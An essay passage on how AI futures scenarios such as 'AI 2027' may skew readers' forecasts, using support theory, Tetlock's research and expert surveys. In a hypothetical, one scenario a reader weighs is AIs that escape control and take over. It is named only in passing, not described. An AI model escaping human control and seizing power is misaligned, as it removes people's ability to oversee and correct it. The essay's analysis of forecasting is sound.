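The number of stories about each kind of future could matter too, not only their vividness. According to support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and they give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is likelier than a death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Splitting up a possibility in this way, called unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

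People might take the longer list as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take a phone digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Readers tend to underrate the possibilities that a set of stories leaves out. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) starts from the observation that someone judging one possibility groups all the others together. Support theory implies that the group seems to have less evidence behind it than its members would if considered separately. *AI 2027* offers two endings that both describe fast progress in detail, and it leaves out slow progress.

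A reader might give rapid AI progress by 2035 a 20% chance and everything else 80%. Then she reads four stories about rapid progress and judges them one at a time. She gives 12% to AIs that escape control and take over, 10% to a small group that controls a superintelligence, 10% to a deal between the US and China that slows everything down, and 8% to rogue AIs that spread chaotically. She has read no stories about the rest, so "everything else" stays at 80%. Her numbers add up to 120%, so she scales them down to reach 100%.

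Now suppose she had read four stories about disappointing progress instead. She gives 25% to models no longer improving, 25% to investors pulling out before that happens, 30% to companies and governments adopting AI slowly, and 20% to a war or law stopping the work. Rapid progress is still a single item on her list, at 20%.

| | Four stories about rapid progress | Four stories about everything else |
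| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid progress | 12 + 10 + 10 + 8 = 40 | 20 |
| Everything else | 80 | 25 + 25 + 30 + 20 = 100 |
| Total before scaling | 120 | 120 |
| Rapid progress after scaling | 33% | 17% |

I made up these numbers, but support theory predicts a difference in this direction. Her estimate is twice as high in one case as in the other, though neither set of stories contained any evidence about AI. If she runs a program that is worth its cost only when the chance of rapid progress is above 25%, whether she goes ahead with it depends on which set she read.

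Disappointing progress is especially vulnerable to this because it can happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios can make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A shortage of electricity, a lost lawsuit, a chip factory fire or a hospital scandal could each hold AI back, and each looks unlikely. But as with the crash, the war and the unrest in the AI Futures Project's example, the chance that at least one of them happens can be high, and no single story would show that.

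### More stories may not be the cure

Adding skeptical scenarios would make the set less one-sided, but work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political forecasts for about two decades, suggests that it could also distort readers' judgment. In exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists thought through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes tended to add up to well over 100%. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had generally forecast better, were more susceptible than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory and could more easily dismiss a scenario that didn't fit it.

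A careful reader of eight stories, four about fast AI progress and four about slow, might give each one too high a probability. She can scale her estimates down to total 100%, but the mix of stories still determines how she divides that total. If she has read as many slow stories as fast ones, she may drift toward even odds, a forecast that nobody has argued for.

Counting cases seems to improve readers' judgment more than adding stories does. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had a heart attack and were also over 55. In 65% of the answers, the second percentage was higher than the first, which is impossible. When the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% of students made the mistake. That share fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over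 55.

A scenario could do this by opening with a count, for example that AGI arrives by 2030 in 40 of the 100 futures its writers consider plausible, and that events go roughly as described here in two of those 40. (These numbers are invented too.) The count takes one sentence, and the AI Futures Project already has a model that produces many simulated futures. A skeptic who finds writing a scenario too daunting could instead give a short list of what happens in the other 60.

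### How much of this applies to real readers

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so they say the results don't measure how common those errors are elsewhere. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, ran similar experiments and found that significantly fewer people committed the fallacy when they had a mild financial incentive. The rate fell dramatically when participants could consult each other, and fell more in groups of three than in pairs. Charness and colleagues seriously doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

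That matters here because few people read *AI 2027* in isolation, as a student answering a questionnaire would. They argue about it with friends and colleagues, and they can easily find its critics online. Marcus thought less of it after examining it closely. Nanda, the donor who found it scarily plausible, still expected slower progress. But a group discussion probably corrects readers' judgment less when everyone has read the same story than when somebody disagrees.

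The evidence on unpacking is mixed as well. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that people's probabilities sometimes add up to more than they should and sometimes to less. Under support theory, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but sometimes they fall short. A reader who knows little about AI might give low probabilities to every outcome, including the futures she has just read four stories about.

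Even if the laboratory results all hold up, they leave open how much, and for how long, stories about AI change readers' forecasts. Carroll's students imagined an election that everyone had heard of, with two possible winners. A reader thinking about AI in 2035 may have no prior estimate, so a story might affect her more. The effect might also fade within a week, or grow as the story keeps coming up in conversation. And because people choose what to read, finding that readers of *AI 2027* expect AGI sooner than other people do wouldn't show that the story persuaded them. They may have picked it up because they were already worried.

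No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how an AI scenario changes its readers' estimates. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, *Plateau*, both, or a page of plain forecasts, and asking them for the chance of AGI by 2035 before reading, right after, and three months later. If the plain forecasts changed estimates as much as the stories did, Marcus's worry about vividness would look exaggerated. If people who read both stories ended up with the same estimates they started with, presenting both sides would at least do no harm.

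### Readers in government

There is hardly any evidence about policymakers beyond Vance, who, in Marcus's words, "claims to have read it". There doesn't seem to be any public record of him or another official making a decision because of *AI 2027*. The Government Office for Science gives British officials five scenarios, two of them about slow progress, so a civil servant who reads only those five sees a more even selection than someone who follows the argument online.

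Marcus nevertheless thinks stories of imminent AGI have done harm. He approves of what he takes to be their aim, getting people to act, and says governments have done far too little about AI. But he argues that the stories work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is close. He also thinks stories about a conflict between the United States and China frighten hawks in both countries into giving more money and power to the companies racing fastest. In his view, such stories encourage short-term measures such as export controls at the expense of long-term research into kinds of AI that would be easier to control.

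Some of this could happen even if every reader judged the probabilities perfectly. An investor who correctly sees a 10% chance of an enormous payoff may still invest, and a general may prepare for a 10% chance of losing a war. So Marcus's complaint is partly about the subject of the stories, and more accurate readers wouldn't fix that part. But he names no investor or official who acted on the story, and AI companies were raising huge sums well before April 2025. A hawkish general who read a skeptical scenario about a chip glut and a bored public might worry less about losing the race, though he might be wrong to.

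### Experts who may be too slow

A one-sided set of stories would harm readers' judgment most if the stories were wrong, and the case for balance is weakest on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, a year after *AI 2027* came out. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

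The institute's definition of AGI is demanding: it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and so would reach 50% only at some later date. The fast stories may have influenced other readers, but this panel's forecasts are still far from 2027.

But in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who have never read a vivid scenario can also be badly wrong, by assuming that next year will be like last year. For them, a story about rapid change may offset that error by introducing an opposite one.

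For example, suppose the true chance of AGI by 2035 is 30%. Someone who starts at 10% and reads only stories about fast progress might move to 20%, which is closer. Someone who starts at 60%, after years on forums where everybody expects AGI soon, might move to 70%. Stories about slow progress would help the second reader but make the first reader's estimate worse. No single set of stories suits both readers, and in practice nobody knows the true figure.

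The institute's evidence is about benchmarks, though, so we can learn little from it about slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that models may improve quickly. After reading *AI 2027*, someone could correctly expect much better models by 2030 but then wrongly assume that her local hospital will have replaced its radiologists by 2031. The stories nobody has written might help her avoid that mistake, because their writers would have to explain what the hospital was doing in the meantime.
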